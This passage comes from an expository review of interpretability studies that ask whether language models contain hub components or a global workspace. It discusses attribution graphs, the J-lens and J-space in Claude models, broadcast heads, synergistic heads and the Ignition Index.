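Here kᵢ is the node's total number of edges and kᵢ_g is the number that belong to group g. The coefficient is 0 if all the edges belong to one group. Network scientists usually group edges by the module of the node at the other end, which suits Shanahan's connector hubs. For graphs pooled from several prompts, grouping edges by the prompt they come from is simpler.

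Take an invented example that pools two small graphs. In one, the model completes a citation with "95". In the other, it answers "16 + 49 =" with "65". The two graphs share only the "6 + 9" feature, and their edges are:

- **Citation:** journal name → founding year and say 95; citation format → say 95; volume number → 6 + 9 and say 95; founding year → 6 + 9 and say 95; 6 + 9 → say 95.
- **Sum:** numbers to add → 6 + 9 and say 65; 6 + 9 → say 65.

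| Node | In-degree | Out-degree | PageRank | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal name | 0 | 2 | 0.068 | 0 |
| Citation format | 0 | 1 | 0.068 | 0 |
| Volume number | 0 | 2 | 0.068 | 0 |
| Founding year | 1 | 2 | 0.097 | 0 |
| 6 + 9 | 3 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.48 |
| Say 95 | 5 | 0 | 0.296 | 0 |
| Numbers to add | 0 | 2 | 0.068 | 0 |
| Say 65 | 2 | 0 | 0.168 | 0 |

"Say 95" and "6 + 9" both have five edges, and "say 95" has by far the highest PageRank. But all of the edges of "say 95" come from the citation, so only "6 + 9" links the two tasks. It has three edges from the citation and two from the sum, which gives a participation coefficient of 1 − (9/25 + 4/25) = 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two groups. Its PageRank is still just below that of "say 65", which has only two edges, because PageRank accumulates towards the outputs.

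Pooling also creates paths that don't exist in any single run of the model. In the table, about 18% of the score of "say 65" comes from the journal name, founding year and volume number through "6 + 9", even though the model never processes the citation and the sum in the same run.

High participation in a pooled graph shows only that two tasks use the same feature. A feature that is active whenever a short answer is expected would score just as high without contributing to any particular answer. A better test for integration would take the graph for a single prompt, group its features by function, and look for nodes that connect several groups.

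### Hubs in wrong answers

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured such statistics in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The researchers asked Llama-3 8B Instruct questions that require combining several passages, drawn from three collections. For each collection, they made graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers.

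The graphs for correct answers had longer paths, more edges per node and a lower maximum PageRank. In the graphs for incorrect answers, influence was concentrated on a few nodes. The differences were in the same direction for Qwen3 8B. If integrating evidence required one dominant hub, one would expect influence to be more concentrated in the graphs for correct answers.

This is only weak evidence against a connective core, because Guo and colleagues combined all the features at each token position and layer into a single node. A dominant node in their graphs represents a place in the text, such as a name in a retrieved passage, rather than a feature that many tasks share. Maximum PageRank also depends on graph size, and Guo and colleagues report no control for it. The scores sum to 1, so the average is 0.01 with 100 nodes and 0.001 with 1,000.

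The graphs contain information about whether an answer is right. A classifier trained on them was on average 11.53% more accurate than the model's own judgments of its answers. On questions with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages, Guo and colleagues also raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6% by strengthening attention within the question and weakening early attention to the passages. They did not change any hub, so the effect of a dominant node on the answer remains untested.

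### Influential features and the answer

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested more directly whether the most influential features determine the answer. They used Gemma-2-2B, one of the open-weights models for which Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made attribution graphs available.

Their method infers what each feature in a graph does by measuring its activity on a few related prompts. One feature in the Dallas graph was most active on the word "is", which suggested that it detected that word. On other prompts it was active on "is", "the" or "as", always just before "capital", so it more likely helps the model say "capital". The researchers then grouped features that shared a role and a name.

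To test the groups, they tried to redirect the model from one answer to another, for example from Sacramento to Austin. They suppressed the features for the original city, state or capital and amplified the corresponding features for the new one. For comparison, they did the same with the most influential features in each graph and with random features from the same layers. The table gives the share of pairs for which the new answer appeared.

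| Question | Grouped features | Most influential features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 7.1% | 1.1% |

The comparison with influential features is fair because Birardi and Paulo matched the total influence of the two sets. Influence is therefore a poor guide to which features decide between Austin and Sacramento. The influential features may still be important. Many of them probably represent what all questions of one kind have in common, such as asking for a capital. Swapping them between two such questions would change little, because both questions need them. A hub would behave the same way in this test, so it could be among the features that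 failed to redirect the answer.

### Grouping features automatically

To compare hubs across many prompts, researchers need to know which features have the same function, and labelling one graph by hand takes an hour or two. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this work by giving each feature an attribution profile, which records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the feature's activation and how much the feature contributed to each likely next word. Its experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct use individual MLP neurons as features.

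For two features on the same prompt, let p be the similarity of their inputs and q the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to 0. The combined similarity is

s = 2pq / (p + q)

averaged over the prompts where both features appear. Two features that respond to the same words (p = 0.9) but promote different answers (q = 0.1) score only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give them 0.5.

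An algorithm then sorts the features into groups. On questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues measured how well separated the groups were on a scale from −1 to 1. With 64 groups, their method scored 0.19, compared with 0.02 or less for three standard methods. Even at 0.19 the groups overlap, so the boundaries between specialists depend partly on the algorithm, and so would any count of the specialists a hub connects.

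The profiles could also show whether a feature's role changes with the task, as a flexible hub's should. The formula compares two features within a prompt, but researchers could instead compare one feature's profiles across tasks. The grouping averages over prompts, which hides such changes.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They have GPT-5 mini describe each feature from text that activates it, then sort the descriptions into groups. This costs 5 to 60 cents per graph. On 100 two-step questions put to Gemma-2-2B, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, for 97 of them. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely.

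They then annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. A second language model chose ten of these for human review, and the reviewers found two interesting. In one, the model has to complete "won the Academy Award for Best", and groups for animation, documentaries and other categories are active at the same time. No group shuts out the others, whereas a winning coalition in Shanahan's core would. But one example is weak evidence, and a model that assigns probabilities to several next words would be expected to keep several candidates active near its output.

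Patel and colleagues searched these graphs for surprising computations, not for recurring features. A collection like theirs would be good for counting recurring features, provided the count was adjusted for how often each feature appears in general. A feature in 80% of all graphs has an 11% chance of appearing in all of ten unrelated graphs (0.8¹⁰), while for a feature in 5% of graphs the chance is about one in ten trillion. An unadjusted count would therefore rank the most common features highest, even though an unexpected recurrence, like that of "6 + 9" in citations, would be much stronger evidence of a shared operation.

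### How the method shapes the hubs

Pruning strongly affects a node's degree. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues got graphs of 236, 137, 55 or 27 nodes, depending on the threshold. A node in the smallest graph can have at most 26 neighbours, and its rank may change as pruning removes other nodes. Pruning also tends to keep features that influence the chosen output, so a feature that prepares information for a later word may drop out. The team's simplified diagrams omit still more, including "boring" but necessary features such as one for "this is a math problem". A search for hubs in the published diagrams would miss the features most likely to have a general supporting role.

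A feature's out-degree also depends on the dictionary. With a separate dictionary for each layer, one graph contained a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer dictionary replaced the chain with layer 1 features that write to many layers. On this prompt, it shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. A feature in such a graph may therefore have a high out-degree because it replaces a whole chain, and the original model may have no single component with that many connections.

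One way round the limits of single prompts is to calculate the connection between two features from the weights, as Elhage and colleagues did for components. The difficulty is interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a strong connection by accident even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the connection Vᵢⱼ by a measure of how often the features occur together:

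corrected Vᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the source and target, and E is the average over a large body of text. The corrected connections are much easier to interpret. However, some that were extremely weak become strong, because the two features are so often active together. Frequently active features can thus look central in this graph as well.

For finding hubs, the most serious omission in attribution graphs is that attention heads are not nodes. Heads are part of the edges, and because their attention is frozen, the graph shows what a head copied but not why it attended there. In the antonym circuit, the antonym features help turn "small" into "large" by changing where heads attend, and Lindsey and colleagues present this as a counterexample to their own method. The graph would also miss most of the effect of GPT-2's inhibition heads, as RelP does.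 Luger and colleagues' later tool fills part of this gap by breaking attention down into features, one head at a time.

### A graph of heads built from weights

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, make the heads themselves the nodes and use no prompts at all. Each head in GPT-2 Small writes to a 64-dimensional part of the 768-dimensional residual stream. It reads from three others, one each for its queries, keys and values. The projection kernel measures how far the part that one head writes to coincides with a part that a later head reads from:

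PK = Σᵢ cos² θᵢ, with i = 1, …, 64

The θᵢ are the angles between the best-matched directions of the two parts. The result is 64 if the parts are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal. Two random parts would score about 64²/768 ≈ 5.3.

The strongest connections recover several links in the name circuit, such as one from an inhibition head to a mover head. Head 4.7 is a clear hub in the graph. Its values read from where many earlier heads write, and its output goes where many later heads read. To find other hubs, Yamagiwa and colleagues gave each head an inlet score for best matching the output of earlier heads and an outlet score for best matching the input of later ones. Head 4.7 had the highest inlet score for values and the highest outlet score for keys.

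Head 4.7 is an identity head, meaning it attends mostly to its own position. It reads what earlier heads wrote at a token and writes some version of it back at the same token. This could help relay information, but the residual stream already carries that information forward, and Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the head's contribution from the residual stream's. The head is connected like a hub, but it belongs to none of the groups in the name circuit, and there is no evidence yet that a task needs it.

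Head 0.1, the first-layer head shared by the circuits for names and number series, has the highest outlet score for values. The scores are not adjusted for a head's layer, although head 0.1 can write to 132 later heads, head 4.7 to 84, and a head in the last layer to none.

The choice of measure also affects which heads look like hubs. Over all pairs of heads, the projection kernel largely agrees with the older measure from Elhage and colleagues, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, which are the ones that determine the apparent hubs, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. The kernel weights all directions equally, so a direction in which a head writes almost nothing counts as much as its main one.

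BLOOM-560M also has identity heads with high scores, so the pattern is not unique to GPT-2 Small. The method ignores MLP layers, and nobody yet knows whether it works on large models, many of which have heads that share keys and values. In Qwen2-0.5B, that sharing produced too many ties to rank the heads. A simple next step would be to ablate head 4.7 in GPT-2 Small on a range of tasks to see whether later heads depend on its copies.

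## Direct tests for a workspace in language models

Circuits and attribution graphs can show which parts of a model several tasks share. A connective core would also have to broadcast what it holds, and specialists would have to compete for access to it. Three studies from 2026 test for these properties directly. The largest is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic.

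In theories like Baars's, people can put whatever is in the workspace into words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for representations the model is ready to put into words, then tested whether the same representations do the other jobs of a workspace. They take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. Suppose a researcher slightly changes the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian, which is a matrix of derivatives, describes the effect of small changes. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 passages similar to the model's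 training text:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], with t′ ≥ t

Here h is the residual stream. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ replaces all the remaining layers with one fixed matrix. The model's usual final step then gives a probability for every token:

lens(h) = softmax( W_U norm(J_ℓ h) )

where norm rescales the vector, W_U turns it into scores and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top few tokens serve as a description of the activation.

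Averaging an activation's effects over many passages separates what it represents from how the model uses it in one prompt. When the prompt asks how many legs a spider has, a representation of spiders makes "8" more likely. Across many passages, it should mostly make words such as "spider" more likely.

### The J-space

Each vocabulary token has a J-lens vector at every layer ℓ, which is the token's row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. The vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions in the residual stream, so a long enough weighted sum of J-lens vectors could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a short weighted sum can reproduce, with no negative weights and usually at most 25 vectors.

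An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set. For example, it might be three parts "spider" and one part "legs". No short list of words describes the rest of the activation, which is most of it, since the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model and just give the next token in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues therefore place the workspace between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers.

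To test what a concept does, they swap it for another. If V contains the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", and c gives the amounts of each in the activation h, the new activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two amounts. Everything outside these two directions stays the same.

### Report and control

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. Replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". This is expected because the method selects directions by their effect on the model's output.

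A better test starts from concept vectors made without the lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations on prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]" and split each resulting vector into its J-space component and the rest. The J-space component held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping along it brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest of the vector at the same strength. That 5% fell to zero when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

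The model can also report a concept it was not about to output. The researchers added the J-lens vector for a concept such as "lightning" while the model read a user's message, then asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. The model named the right concept in most trials.

Instructions can change the J-space too. While Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting, an instruction to think about citrus fruits put "orange" in the J-space. An instruction to evaluate 3² − 2 produced "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". But mentioning a concept in the prompt had nearly the same effect as an instruction to focus on it, so the model has less control than these examples suggest.

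### Reasoning with unspoken concepts

The most important test for distinguishing a workspace from a component that only keeps other circuits running is whether it carries content those circuits use, and there is good evidence for such content. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

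Gurnee and colleagues again tested whether the J-space was special. They built vectors for the unspoken concepts without using the lens, then split each vector into a J-space component and a remainder, as before. Swapping the J-space component redirected 61% of answers. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, but only 6% when the concept could not re-enter the J-space.

Broadcast requires one representation to serve many operations. To test this, the researchers made the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts that asked for a capital, a language or a continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps at normal strength gave the correct answer for the swapped-in item, rising to 101 at double strength. The normal-strength swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for numbers.

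The evidence for broadcast is strong for countries and weak for numbers. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or its representation of a number may not match the vector for the corresponding word.

### What bypasses the J-space

Shanahan expected routine behaviour to bypass the core. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight prose passages whose language the prompt never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal representations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

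Line length gave a similar result. A model that continues text with fixed-width lines has to track how many characters it has written, but no count appeared in the J-space while it did so. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

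The researchers then removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. The widest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected sentiment classification, grammar judgments or multiple-choice knowledge questions. The ablated model's summaries, translations and sonnets were much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

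This uneven damage is what we should expect if the J-space is a connective core, but removing word-like directions might simply make it harder for the model to find words. The tasks that survived mostly require the model to choose or extract an answer, while those that suffered mostly require it to produce one. Trivia questions suffered even though multiple-choice knowledge questions did not, and recalling a fact is not obviously more flexible than recognising it. Against this explanation, the model still predicted most ordinary text well, and mathematics problems were much less affected when it could write out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues concede that they cannot predict in advance which tasks will need the J-space.

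### Competition for the workspace

A typical activation contains about 25 active J-lens vectors, but many of them represent related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any point across all layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When a list switched from animals to colours, the first colour displaced most of the animals.

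However, two thoughts can sometimes be present together. In one experiment, the model copied a sentence while concentrating on two things. The table shows how often the second was present at tokens where the first was, and includes a control in which the second came from a separate prompt.

| The model concentrates on | Both present | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated concepts | 46% | 53% |
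| A concept and a sum | 9% | 29% |

Two concepts appeared together in the space almost as often as chance would predict, but when the model had to hold a concept while doing a sum, the concept was largely absent from the tokens where the answer appeared. Only the result for sums resembles the exclusive access that Shanahan described. Even then, the two tasks mostly used the space at different tokens, and the answer to the sum still appeared somewhere in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the sum was the model's only task.

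In the brain, a stimulus enters the workspace through ignition, a sudden all-or-none jump in activity once the stimulus is strong enough. To test for ignition in a language model, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' token vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From about the layer where the workspace starts, they settled near one country or the other. The change was somewhat sharper in the J-space, but it also occurred in the rest of the activation, so the result does not show that the J-space caused activations to settle on one country. A layer that identifies countries would produce the same jump without any competition for a shared space.

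Anthropic published several invited replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of workspace theory, call the work a landmark. But their first draft objected that it had not shown ignition and that 25 concepts was far more than the three or four items people hold in working memory. They consider the later experiments evidence of limited capacity, though not necessarily of limits like those in people.

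### Directions rather than components

The J-space is a set of directions rather than a set of hub components. Dehaene and Naccache note that this differs from their own theory, which predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space runs through ordinary units that also carry other information. They consider the difference largely irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious, but it matters a great deal to a search for hubs, because two tasks could use the same workspace without sharing any heads, much as the entity-tracking circuits in CodeLlama-13B shared directions for position.

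Many components read and write these directions. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each MLP layer responds to a J-lens vector from the layer before, compared with a random direction. The two responses were about equal before the workspace. Within it, the response to J-lens vectors was roughly ten times as strong, and it fell again near the output. They also matched each neuron with the direction closest to its weights, choosing from equal numbers of J-lens vectors and neighbouring neurons' directions. The share of neurons that matched a J-lens vector rose from about 15% before the workspace to 60–65% within it.

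This result follows partly from the definition of J-lens vectors. They are directions in which a small change has a large average effect on the output, and a change can have a large effect because the next layer amplifies it. The definition does not explain why the amplification begins where the readouts become meaningful, so the result is still informative about the model.

This shared format could also help explain why MLP layers dominate the shared core in Llama-3.2-3B. If nearly every MLP layer in the middle of a model reads from and writes to the same set of directions, those layers will appear in the circuits for many tasks even if no single layer is central. Nobody has tested this explanation in that model.

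Attention heads are better candidates for hub components. Gurnee and colleagues scored each head in the workspace layers on how strongly it amplifies J-lens vectors and how faithfully it copies them (for example, whether "France" comes out as "France"). They called the top 1% of heads "broadcast heads". As a control, they randomly rotated the whole set of J-lens vectors, which preserves the angles between them, and found that no heads copied the rotated vectors nearly as well.

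When the researchers switched off the broadcast heads, 67% of the top 25 words in the J-space remained at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when they removed random heads from the same layers. The model reported implanted concepts in 9% of trials instead of 54%. Its next-word prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

These heads carry content, occupy the middle layers and matter much more for some behaviour than for ordinary prediction. They resemble the components of a connective core more closely than the heads found by comparing circuits do. But the experiments do not show whether they belong to the circuits of many different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues note that heads carrying function vectors lie at similar depths, so it is worth checking whether they are the same heads.

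The J-lens is also limited to vectors for single tokens, so it shows "blackmail" as the fragment "black". It lists concepts without showing how they relate. The researchers don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, so they have no mechanism for the competition at the centre of Shanahan's account.

Most of the evidence concerns Claude models, whose weights are not public. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, reports in the invited commentary an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic has released code for the lens, so others can also test the claims about broadcast and broadcast heads.

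### A synergistic core

Shanahan co-authored another study, *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026), which looked for synergy, or information that two sources provide together but neither provides alone. Suppose two switches control one light, which is on when exactly one switch is up. The position of one switch gives no information about whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it. Redundant information, by contrast, is available from either source alone.

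Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain the calculation. The information that two sources X₁ and X₂ give about a target Y has four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Researchers can measure only three totals (the information from each source and from both together), so they need a rule for one of the parts. A common rule sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). The synergistic part is then

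I(X₁, X₂; Y) − max{ I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y) }

For the light, this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues applied a version of this calculation that follows information over time. They had models from several families, including Gemma, Llama and Qwen, write 100-token responses to prompts covering six kinds of cognitive task. At each token, they recorded the size of every attention head's output. They then calculated synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads and ranked the heads by the balance between the two.

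Heads in the middle layers had the most synergistic interactions, while those in early and late layers were mostly redundant. In a DeepSeek model, the same pattern appeared among experts, which are alternative MLP blocks, only some of which the model uses for each token. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

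The researchers also treated heads as nodes in a network and used the synergy between two heads as the strength of their connection. This network had higher global efficiency than a similar network based on redundancy, meaning that short paths of strong connections join most pairs of heads. The redundancy network divided more clearly into modules. Earlier research had found the same contrast in the human brain.

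These connections are statistical relations between activations, not routes in a traced circuit. Two heads can have high synergy without either one reading what the other wrote. A head that copies "France" and later copies "Italy" with equal strength gives the same value both times, so the measurements also leave out what the heads carry. High global efficiency therefore doesn't show that information travels quickly between the heads, or that they broadcast anything.

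Ablation provides some causal evidence for the core. Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' output more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also reduced accuracy on a mathematics test more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads reduced accuracy least. In a small Qwen model, reinforcement learning improved mathematics performance more when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads than when it updated only the redundant half or a random half. Ordinary training on worked solutions showed no such difference.

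However, the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads come from the whole model. The results may therefore show only that middle layers matter more for mathematics. Comparing synergistic heads with other heads in the same layers would show whether synergy itself matters.

The ranking also reflects only pairs of heads, as Riedl and Rosas point out, so it cannot detect information that exists only in larger groups. The synergistic core and the J-space occupy roughly the same part of the model, which is weak evidence that they are the same. A head could rank high on synergy without carrying J-space content, and a broadcast head that copies the same concept as its neighbours might look redundant.

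### The Ignition Index

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, tries to measure ignition with one number. He trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, at each layer to detect a linguistic property such as whether a sentence is grammatical. He then fits an S-shaped curve to the probe's accuracy across the layers:

accuracy(ℓ) = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

The index is β, which is high if accuracy rises abruptly around layer ℓ₀ and low if it rises gradually.

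The average index was 130.0 for standard transformers and 68.7 for Mamba models, which have no attention. Rahbar takes the difference as a sign that attention supports workspace-like broadcasting. When he shuffled the labels to leave nothing real to detect, the average fell from 113.1 to 11.8. The index therefore responds to real information, but this control does not show that a sudden rise in accuracy comes from a workspace.

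The values are also hard to interpret. In Rahbar's formula, accuracy makes most of its rise over 4.39/β layers, where β is the index, so an index of 130 would correspond to 0.03 layers and an index of 68.7 to 0.06. The probes cannot distinguish these two widths because they measure accuracy only at whole layers. The averages may depend heavily on a few extreme fits, although the gap between transformers and Mamba grew when Rahbar left out fits that had reached the ceiling.

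Ignition in the brain is a sudden response to increasing stimulus strength, whereas the index measures a sudden change from one layer to the next. Rahbar also varied the strength of the input by hiding or corrupting words. He predicted sharper transitions with stronger input and in larger models, but the results confirmed neither prediction. The experiments with mixtures of country names in Claude are closer to the brain experiments, because the researchers examined how activations changed with the input itself.

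Even a perfect index would not identify hub components, because a probe shows only that information is present in a layer, not that other parts of the model use it. If one specialised MLP layer computed whether a sentence was grammatical, probe accuracy would jump at that layer even if the result was not broadcast to other components.

### Broadcast without a hub

The residual stream carries whatever a component writes to every later component at the same position. If that counts as broadcasting, then all information in a transformer would be broadcast, the J-space would not be special, and no hub would be necessary.

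The experiments on Claude suggest that information can reach a component without affecting it, because each component reads only certain directions in the residual stream. The length of a line was in the stream whether or not the model was asked about it, but the model could report it only when it also appeared in the J-space. Likewise, most of a concept's representation lay outside the J-space and had little effect on the answer. All components share the residual stream, and the J-space appears to be a format within it that many of them can use.

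This reply supports the existence of a workspace but does not show that hub components are needed. Within one token position, a shared format is enough, since any component that writes in it can reach every later one. Between positions, only attention can move information, so a concept that the model worked out at one word has to pass through attention heads to affect the answer several words later. Hub components are therefore most likely to be heads that copy workspace content between positions, and the large effect of removing Claude's broadcast heads supports this.

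### No way back to earlier layers

In the brain, the specialized processors that receive a broadcast can also send signals back. A transformer has no loops within a single pass, so an MLP layer a quarter of the way up cannot read what a head halfway up has written in the same pass. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) include anatomy among the key differences between Claude and people, and consider the near absence of self-sustaining recurrent activity an important difference.

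Attention at a given layer can retrieve only what earlier layers wrote at previous positions, so even at the next token, the result from halfway up is still out of reach for the MLP layer below. The same limit may explain why GPT-2 Medium's inhibition heads did so little in the colour task.

Gurnee and colleagues reply that a network without loops can imitate one with loops for as many steps as it has layers. Applying the rule hₙ₊₁ = f(hₙ) ten times gives the same result as passing through ten layers that each compute f. The J-lens shows Claude Opus 4.5 working through several steps in this way. As it calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in successively later layers.

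The argument shows that layers can replace loops in principle, but the arithmetic example shows only a sequence of steps, not specialists responding to one another. A specialist could respond to a broadcast only if a later layer contained a copy of that specialist or a different component that does the same job. The broadcast found in Claude therefore runs only forward, unlike the two-way exchange in Shanahan's core.

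Each token a model writes becomes input for the next pass, so its early layers can process conclusions that its later layers reached. This allows any number of further steps, but each one passes through a single token, which carries far less information than the residual stream. This feedback may explain why removing the J-space harmed performance on mathematics problems less when the model wrote out its steps.

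Some newer models do have loops. Huginn-3.5B, which Rahbar tested, runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Its index was 234.8 across repetitions and 111.0 across layers, though these values have the same problems as the others. Such a model would allow a better test of the recurrence objection, because researchers could swap a concept after one repetition and see whether the components that had produced it respond differently in the next.
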